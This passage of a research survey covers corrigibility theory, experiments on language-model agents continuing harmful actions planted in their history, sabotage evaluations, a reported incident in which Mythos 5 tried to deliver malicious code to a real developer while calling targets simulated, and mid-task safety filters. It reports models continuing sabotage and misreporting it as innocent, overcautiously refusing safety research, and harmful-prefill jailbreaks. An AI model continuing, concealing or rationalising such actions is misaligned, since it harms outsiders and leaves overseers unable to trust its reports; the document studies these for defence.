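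Christiano supports the second premise by arguing that an agent doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off button. The third premise excludes an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals. Such an agent could have a reason to resist if its goals differed even slightly from the overseer's.

A numerical example shows how important the fourth premise is. Suppose each round of correction removes half of the existing error and then adds 1 unit of new error, so the error settles at 2 units. If the agent accepts correction only while the error is below 5 units, it stays in the basin unless a single shock adds 3 units or more.

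If a flaw makes the agent slightly worse at noticing its own errors, so that each round removes only a tenth of them, an error that starts at 2 units passes 5 after five rounds. The most serious objection to the argument is that an error can damage the disposition to accept correction. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* lists an agent's willingness to update its goals as the first condition for convergence, but an agent that has lost this willingness may see no reason to restore it.

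Critics add that an agent can change in very many ways, and the argument holds only if the agent corrects all the harmful ones. If there were 1,000 kinds of harmful change and the agent had an independent 99.9% chance of correcting each, it would correct them all only 37% of the time. Defenders reply that the chances aren't independent, since a single motive, such as wanting to do what the overseer wants, could lead the agent to correct every kind. That reply is reasonable for changes that leave the motive intact, but it doesn't address changes to the motive itself.

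Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that people could supply the corrections the agent needs. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm is the situation it faces once it has carried out large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own goals. Training against visible faults may hide a deeper flaw instead of removing it. The system can help look for such flaws, but it is also guessing about conditions it hasn't met yet.

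In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that the system could report problems as they began to appear. Gillen agreed that it could, but expected many changes to happen too quickly, because a mind usually notices all at once that it no longer endorses a habit. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen accepts that better testing improves the odds, but considers this approach almost certain to fail. Gillen bases this conclusion on informal estimates of how many flaws could escape testing, and admits that this method can exaggerate the risk.

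Another worry is that the agent converges on the wrong preferences. Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted, for example by an unwillingness to hear arguments against their moral beliefs. An agent that gets better at serving those preferences doesn't correct the distortion. A corrigible agent at least leaves the overseer free to change course later, but Dai answers that an overseer who avoids criticism may never do so.

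Christiano calls the argument informal and accepts that some small changes would still push an agent out of the basin. He also concedes that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't adequately protect against failures there. The argument is therefore weakest after an error, when unfamiliar situations are common and a guarantee from every reachable state is most needed.

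### Corrigibility over many steps

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the informal argument with theorems. The agent has five separate goals: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. These are weighted so that safety takes priority over the task, as with the ordered norms above. In a single round with exact goals and perfect planning, the agent's best policy is to wait for human approval, whatever it observes.

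For longer runs, Nayebi calls an agent corrigible if, in every round before shutdown, it:

- shuts down on request;
- leaves the off switch alone and doesn't increase the expected loss of human control, compared with doing nothing;
- creates only agents that meet these conditions in all future rounds;
- otherwise pursues its task.

The definition covers every round, but the main theorem for agents with learned, slightly inaccurate goals is a guarantee from the start. It limits the probability that, at any point in a run of T rounds, the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. If p is the bound for a single round and γ is the discount factor, the bound for the whole run is

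p · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

The bound grows more than tenfold with each extra round, because the theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds, and no choice of weights achieves this unless γ is below 0.1. Even if p is one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 by the seventh round and no longer limits anything. The theorem is therefore of little use for an agent that plans many steps ahead.

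A second result concerns a meter of lost control, which runs from 0 to 1. In runs without a violation, the probability that the meter rises above λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, the bound is 96%.

Neither result limits the risk after a violation. The first covers the run only up to its first violation, and the second excludes runs that contain one. An agent could therefore satisfy both and still never admit to a lie. The assumptions have a similar gap. The agent's learned goals must be accurate in every history, but its planning only has to be near-optimal on average, measured from the start, so it can be poor in rare histories.

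Nayebi extends the guarantee to new agents by requiring each one to inherit the original's five goals. If an attacker overwrites those goals, the guarantee no longer applies. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether that agent will ever violate the conditions. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running. A test that worked on every agent could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. An operator who discovers that an agent's goals have been overwritten would do better to replace it with a trusted copy than to rely on a general test.

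## How language-model agents behave after earlier errors

Only experiments can show whether a real coding agent that has overwritten the wrong file will repair the damage or carry on, and results differ widely between models. Several recent models almost never start a harmful course of action but often continue one that is already in their context.

### How one error leads to others

A language model first learns from human-written text, and developers then usually train it further on examples of good work. When the model acts as an agent, its context fills with its own output instead. After a mistake, it has to choose its next action in a situation that those examples rarely contain.

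Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert also meets. Its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, a first error at step 1 spoils T steps, a first error at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

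ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

For ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.5 for a task of 100 steps and about 50 for a task of 1,000 steps, so a task ten times as long has about a hundred times the expected loss. If the agent got back on course immediately after each error, the expected number of bad steps would be εT, which is 0.01 for the shorter task and 0.1 for the longer one.

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent attempts the task, and the expert then shows what they would have done in each situation the agent reached. The agent trains on these demonstrations along with the earlier examples, and the process repeats, so the training data come to include what to do after the agent's own errors. The expected loss grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided that the expert could recover from any single error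 with little added loss. This condition fails if, for example, the agent has deleted the last backup, because the expert then has no good action to demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on situations it reached itself. But if the model makes a serious error in 1% of tasks, only 1% of its runs contain any information about what to do after such an error.

### Wrong answers in the context

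The T² bound assumes the worst case after an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens after an error in a very simple task. The model receives a list that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns incorrect.

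If a model had the same probability p of getting each turn right, it would have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns without a mistake, or about 69 turns for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in the main test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

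Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further when they added errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models lasted more turns before their first mistake but were just as prone to self-conditioning.

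These results suggest that correcting old mistakes in the context would help models that answer without reasoning, as would shortening the context. Models that reason before they answer showed no self-conditioning and could carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

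This is good news about random errors, such as a wrong sum, which give a model no reason to make another. But when an agent has misunderstood its task or started on a harmful plan, its context contains many apparent reasons to continue.

### Errors that nobody acts on

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. Most of the errors were bad decisions or invented facts, not tool faults.

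In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or check flagged some kind of problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

The paper illustrates the pattern with another published run. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

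The sample contains only failed runs, so the figures can't show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with one instance reading each. As a partial check, the researchers compared its annotations with human labels of the decisive mistake. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the original error before the mistake that humans had labeled decisive.

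### Recovery in conversation

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, looked directly for recoveries, where a recovery is the first safe reply after an unsafe one. They asked 48 students to trick a small chatbot, Minerva-7B, into giving harmful answers, mostly in Italian, and analysed 597 of the conversations. They used a smaller and a larger version of an automatic classifier to mark each reply as safe or unsafe.

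| | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, conversations with a recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| Average length of an unsafe spell | 1.6 turns | 2.1 turns |
| Average length of the safe spell that followed | 3.7 turns | 2.3 turns |

These numbers are rough. The two classifiers agreed with human judgements on only 77% and 70% of conversations. Students usually moved on after an attack worked, so many conversations ended before the model could recover. A safe reply may also just mean the student asked something harmless. The study still shows that one unsafe reply doesn't always lead to another, even in a weak model under attack.

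### One sentence about consistency

A tester can also write the harmful history and let the model make only the next choice. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, May 2026) tested 17 models this way, using 100 short scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and research. Each scenario lists three harmful actions the agent has supposedly taken. In one, a student has joined a chat group that trades leaked exam papers, bought a paper and used it to plan their revision. The model then chooses one of four actions: stop and report the matter, pause and ask for a ruling, continue, or do something worse.

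Each model went through the scenarios twice. The first time, its instructions only told it to choose an action. The second time, an extra sentence told it to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. The table shows how often eight of the models chose a harmful action.

| Model | Neutral instructions | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
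| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |

When the three earlier actions were safe, the extra sentence had little effect, and none of the 17 models chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. Models differed in how many earlier harmful actions it took to change their behaviour. With the extra sentence, one earlier harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of harmful choices from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6's rate reached 44% after one and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 3% or less after one and reached 76% after two.

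Rodríguez Salgado also shuffled the order of the four choices for five of the models. This hardly changed the results with the extra sentence, but Gemini's rate under neutral instructions fell from 76% to 47%, so part of the 76% came from a preference for a particular position in the list.

The column for neutral instructions is better evidence of ordinary recovery. With three harmful actions in the history, the larger Claude and GPT-5 models did not choose a fourth in any of the 100 scenarios. The extra sentence effectively orders the model to continue, so the second column measures obedience to a harmful instruction as well as the influence of the history. The smaller models may have done better partly because they follow such an instruction less closely. The test also turned off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, and the models could reply only with the label of an action, so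 they had no chance to think through the choice or object.

### The instruction to continue

In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested agents that could act. They built 20 scenarios on topics such as medical privacy, refunds and software releases, each with two tools for inspecting the situation, one harmful action and one safe way to finish. Each agent faced every scenario in three forms:

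- a normal, legitimate task;
- a direct request for the harmful action;
- a history in which another agent has received that request, inspected the situation and is just about to carry it out, followed by the single instruction "Continue".

The histories came from a Qwen model that users had modified to refuse less. The harmful action in each history never ran, and the researchers counted harm only if the agent under test then carried out the action itself.

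| Model | Normal task | Direct request | History and "Continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (modified) | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The first row shows the same modified model that wrote the histories, so its high rates are expected and less informative than the other three rows. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out 80% of the direct requests, but did the same harm in more than half the scenarios when the request was already part of work in progress. The harm rate rose similarly for a version of GPT-5.5 from a third-party provider, from 4 of 19 valid runs to 10 of 19, although that model's history contained the pending action as plain text.

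Wu and colleagues also tested the models on shortened histories. DeepSeek did no harm when given about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the history, but did harm 85% of the time when given all of it, including the pending action. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of the 22 runs where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 runs where it broke off mid-text. A fully specified action seems to matter more than the amount of harmful reasoning before it.

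DeepSeek's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model never completed the task safely in those 60 runs. It ran out of time in 22 and left the matter unresolved in the other 38. Stalling avoids harm for the moment but doesn't repair anything.

Each model was tested only once on each form of each scenario, so the rates are imprecise. A model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true harm rate of almost 14%. The difference is still large for DeepSeek. In nine scenarios it did harm only when it had the history, and there were no scenarios where it did harm only on the direct request.

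### Tests of research sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared how often models start a harmful course of action with how often they continue one already under way. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models the role of a research agent inside an AI company. They were concerned that a model helping with safety research might quietly sabotage it, making later models less safe.

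The tests used 297 scenarios, which differed in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the research threatened the tested model's continued operation. The model had to complete each task without human help. Other language models graded the records, and people reviewed the results.

None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. The two newest, Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help, though all four sometimes completed only part of a task. In an earlier round, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage by Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning.

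The second test began in the middle of a task. A separate model produced realistic records of an agent sabotaging research, and the testers cut them off at various points. The model under test received one of these records as its own history and continued from that point.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Active continuation of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
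| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | 0% | 0% |

The first column of results corresponds to the risk from the start, and the second to the risk from one kind of later state. The remaining 93% for Mythos Preview is not a recovery rate, because a model that doesn't actively continue the sabotage may still fail to report it.

UK AISI also compared the models' private reasoning with what they told the user. When Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference, but it matters for recovery because an operator who reads only the agent's reports would usually get no warning from Mythos Preview.

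These rates apply only once a sabotage attempt is under way, and none of the models started one unprompted. But a model can take over another's work, and then the earlier model's behaviour determines how often the later one inherits such an attempt.

### Whether models notice inserted text

If a model recognises that its history is false, it might treat the errors there as not its own, and its behaviour would then show little about how it handles its own mistakes. Kirk and colleagues found that all four models rarely identified the inserted text as not their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports more complicated results.

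Wang and colleagues began with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent or big-budget video games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text in which the model seemed to favour the other option. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone else had written part of its output, it recognised 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never attributed its own text to someone else. With the most effective wording, it recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

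Noticing the inserted text was partly separate from resisting it. In 32–40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either returned to its usual preference while accepting the text as its own, or identified the text as foreign and followed it anyway. An unfamiliar writing style made Claude models more likely to notice an insertion but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it.

In tests with harmful histories, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted records when asked. The tests had no control group, because the researchers had no comparable records of Opus 4.5 doing serious harm on its own. The model might disown any harmful record, including a genuine one. Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on a set of software tasks, so a denial is weak evidence that a model has detected an inserted record. Some answers also depended on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by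 accident.

The difference from the Institute's finding may depend on whether the models are asked about the alteration. When Wang and colleagues told 14 models to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the alteration unprompted.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, while the Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the change and the Institute found no resulting harm. Mythos 5's reasoning had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

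*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) describes simulations that resumed the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically replace older context with a summary, and the investigators started the simulations using the summary from just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether the attack would be in scope and harmless.

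After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

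The models' reasoning gives some idea of how this happened. Depending on the model, harm to real people or systems was considered at some point in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. When asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models sometimes gave reasons that didn't support their answer. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the investigators identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

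They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts at a legitimate hacking exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
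| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier. Opus 5 attempted delivery in only 1% of these scenarios but often continued the attack when it resumed the real incident. The scenarios start after some failed attempts, while the resumed incident starts with the attack already under way.

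Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports an even lower figure from ordinary use. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught attempts to get around safety or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This rate is per completion and covers a different mix of behaviour, so it isn't directly comparable with the simulations.

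### Why models continue

The simplest explanation is imitation. A model trained to predict the next piece of text tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, including a series of harmful actions. This explains self-conditioning well, because a list of wrong sums gives the model only a pattern to follow. It explains the results in *History Anchors* less well, because the larger Claude and GPT-5 models, given neutral instructions, chose a safe action every time after seeing three harmful ones in a row.

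The model may also use its context to infer what its job is and what people have approved. An agent that takes over a plan in progress may assume that somebody has already authorised the plan. Wu and colleagues include this among their possible explanations, along with a tendency to finish whatever action comes next, but their experiment can't separate the two. They suggest removing the observations, the plan and the pending action from the history in every combination to see which matter.

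In the Mythos 5 experiments, an explicit instruction stopped 22 of 25 attacks, while sixteen facts about the maintainer stopped none. This suggests that Mythos 5 treated the summary mainly as a description of its task. If it had merely been copying its history, the instruction should have had no effect, and if it had been weighing the evidence about harm, the facts should have had some. Treating the summary this way would also help explain why its answers differed from its actions, since a direct question about harm makes assessing harm the task.

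Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to call the behaviour *motivated reasoning*, probably aimed at completing the task. Their main evidence is that the invalid arguments all pointed the same way, and that Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't be the cause. They add that this evidence is indirect because they have no details of how Anthropic trained the model. Their account is compatible with the previous one, because a model can misjudge what people have approved in just those cases where the mistake lets it finish the task.

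Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which complicates all of these explanations and can distort the results in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In 89% of the 100-scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate the danger, although the attacks also broke the rules of the simulated exercise. The investigators left the model out of the resumed incident because it so often called its tool results fabricated.

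A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs. Later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so the investigators can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The same doubt applies to the sabotage tests. Opus 4.7 was the only model that never continued the sabotage, but it also stood out for how often it mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test.

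In July, Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to disregard harmful behaviour just because a model describes its targets that way.

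## Steering language models back to safety mid-task

A language model often completes a harmful action that is already in its context, so researchers have built systems that intervene while the model is working. Some replace a dangerous action, and others stop an answer partway through or steer the model towards a safer one. Most of these systems work in the states that follow an error but have no proof of safety. The one with a proof gives each answer a safety budget, and it helps little once an error has used up that budget.

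### Generation as a control problem

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text that determines the next. It therefore moves from state to state like a car or a robot, and researchers can describe it at two levels:

| | Writing an answer | Acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The condition of the world, which the model knows only through its context |
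| Action | The next token | A whole message, such as "steer left" or a click on a web page |
| Dynamics | The token joins the text | The world responds to the message |
| Failure set | Harmful text | Harmful outcomes |

*From Refusal to Recovery* uses the second description. It defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, because an action whose text looks harmless can still lead to one.

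A chatbot that has started a harmful answer can usually make itself safe by stopping. Most *guardrails*, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, rely on this and block whatever they flag. For an agent, doing nothing can be dangerous. If a model is driving a car that is speeding towards an obstacle and refuses to steer, the car crashes. A coding agent that stops work after overwriting the wrong file leaves the damage for someone else to find.

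### ReGuard

The paper's own filter, ReGuard, uses the safety value function from viability theory, which gives the smallest margin from failure that the best policy can maintain. ReGuard needs this value for each possible action:

Q(z, a) = the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a in state z and then acts as safely as it can

Here z is a language model's internal representation of the agent's recent observations and actions. A small Llama 3.2 model (one billion parameters) learns Q in a simulator and updates its estimate after each step, using the formula that links the safety value of one state to that of the next.

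Q supplies both the monitor and the fallback policy:

1. The main agent proposes an action.
2. If Q is above zero for that action, the action goes ahead.
3. Otherwise the fallback policy takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose steering left, straight and right have values of 4, −1 and −3 metres. If the main agent proposes going straight, the filter steers left instead. If all three values were negative, the filter would still choose the action with the highest value, even though a crash is predicted.

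The formula is less reliable when outcomes are random, because it averages the values of the possible next states. An action with equal chances of leading to a state worth 3 or a state worth −1 can score 1. The monitor would then approve the action, even though it has a 50% chance of making failure unavoidable.

The driving test avoids this problem because the simulated car moves predictably. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and steers around two obstacles to reach a goal. The car moves at a constant speed, so it can't stop. The table shows the results when each system chose every steering action.

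| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the filter with perfect information. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, since ReGuard had trained on this track for 66 hours while GPT-5 had no practice and almost no time to reason. Newer models might do much better.

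ReGuard's monitor also overestimated the chance of recovery. It rejected only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback policy would have failed, though it almost never rejected a safe action.

### Why looking one step ahead is too late

The researchers compared ReGuard with a monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a failure. On its own, this monitor could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate only because stopping the agent ended the simulation, and the agent reached the goal no more often than it did without protection.

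They then paired the one-step monitor with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it controlled the entire run. The combination still brought no substantial improvement, because the monitor handed over control too late.

A planner that looks only one second ahead has the same problem. This car travels at 10 m/s, makes a decision every half second and needs 12 m to turn away from the edge of the road, but the one-step monitor checks only the next 5 m.

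ReGuard also helped when it could only give advice. A second language model played a human driver, and ReGuard gave advice when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. ReGuard was given the direction to steer, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

The evidence from a shopping task is much weaker. The agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while the small model without ReGuard's training succeeded with five. A difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

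ReGuard has no formal safety guarantee. It assesses each action from the agent's current state, with the aim of safety from every reachable state, but the evidence covers only the states in these test runs. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car on an empty road but not for a company's files, staff and customers.

### Predicting harmful text

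*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies similar ideas to the text itself. Its method, BRT-Align, is named after the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states that lead to failure. Each state is a list of numbers the model computes for the latest token, partway through its layers. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, so each state has only one future.

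A separate classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. A small neural network then learns

V(z) = the lowest margin from now to the end of the answer, if nobody intervenes

V differs from ReGuard's value, which shows whether failure is still avoidable. A negative V means only that the model is heading for offensive text, which may still be preventable. BRT-Align acts only when V falls to a chosen threshold. It then tries small random changes to the model's internal numbers and keeps the one that raises V the most.

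The training data combined about 301,000 prompts from BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm, with answers from each of five open models. On average, one version of the monitor flagged offensive answers 7 to 10 tokens in advance. Among prompts that would otherwise have produced an offensive answer, steering made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model.

False alarms were common. For Llama 2, the same version caught 98.5% of offensive answers but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. At these rates, about three in five alarms would be false if 14% of answers were offensive, as they were for Llama 2 on BeaverTails. A false alarm does limited harm because it steers the answer slightly instead of triggering a refusal, but steering did make answers less coherent. For example, one steered answer included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm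 snowstorm".

The same classifier provided the training signal and scored the results, so the steering may partly have learned to exploit the classifier's errors. The classifier was trained on tweets and detects only offensive language, so polite instructions for something dangerous could go undetected. In ordinary use, models also choose tokens partly at random, so the same state can lead to many continuations, some worse than the one BRT-Align predicts. The method has been tested from a sample of intermediate states and has no guarantee for the others.

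### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

A model that could recover by itself would need a filter less often. But Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2's chat model began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. After such an opening, even a model without safety training usually continues safely. When the researchers started the replies of Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

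The weakness has the same form as the gap between the two safety guarantees. For a particular harmful answer,

P(whole answer) = P(first token) · P(the rest | first token)

Training can make a completed harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability that the model starts one. The model then looks safe when measured from the start, but it can still be almost certain to finish a harmful answer once it has begun.

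Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with something harmful and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

To provide that practice, they wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the harmful answer ran for 1 to 100 tokens before the refusal began. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often Llama 2 gave a harmful answer when testers supplied the opening of its response.

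| Harmful tokens already written | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model became only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 51.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later tried to get a similar effect by ordering the training examples into stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the resulting model suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as one trained with a standard method.

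Neither method guarantees safety. Training on recovery examples improves behaviour in sampled intermediate states, but whether it also does so in deeper states has to be tested experimentally.

### Checking at any depth

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment with harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. On one set of requests, 25 harmful tokens cut the refusal rates of several models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. Models trained on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples also refused less often as the harmful opening got longer.

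Their own method relies on the marker that opens an assistant's turn in a conversation. During safety training, the model learns to refuse just after this marker, so inserting it again partway through an answer can prompt the model to reassess what it has written. The method has two versions:

- *Rethinking* makes a temporary copy of the conversation at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the refusal replaces the rest of the answer. If not, the method discards the copy and the model continues.
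- The *probe* adds the marker but generates no extra text. A simple classifier reads the model's internal numbers at that point and stops the answer if they indicate harm.

The table gives results for Google's Gemma 2 after 500 harmful tokens, with the lowest and highest refusal rates across four sets of requests.

| Protection | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 0–1.3% |
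| Training on recovery examples | 47–61% |
| Rethinking | 79–94% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% |

Rethinking also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. On the open models, the probe stayed close to 100% at every depth tested. It rarely interfered with harmless answers, flagging 0.4% of Gemma 2's replies to innocent questions that contain alarming words. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, regardless of answer length.

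The probe worked well even on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused when asked to rethink. The model contained the information needed to recognise the harm but didn't act on it. Zhang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart immediately after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer went on, so a check made only at the start misses some of the best evidence.

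Further training can also weaken recovery. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of Gemma 2 with recovery training fell from 90% to about 10% at a depth of 100 tokens. The probe still exceeded 99% after 1,000 steps. An operator who adapts a model to a new job should therefore test its recovery again, even if the new training data is harmless.

All these rates apply to sampled intermediate states. The harmful openings were written answers to harmful requests, all from a single GPT model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. The probe may respond quite differently to a harmful sequence of tool calls.

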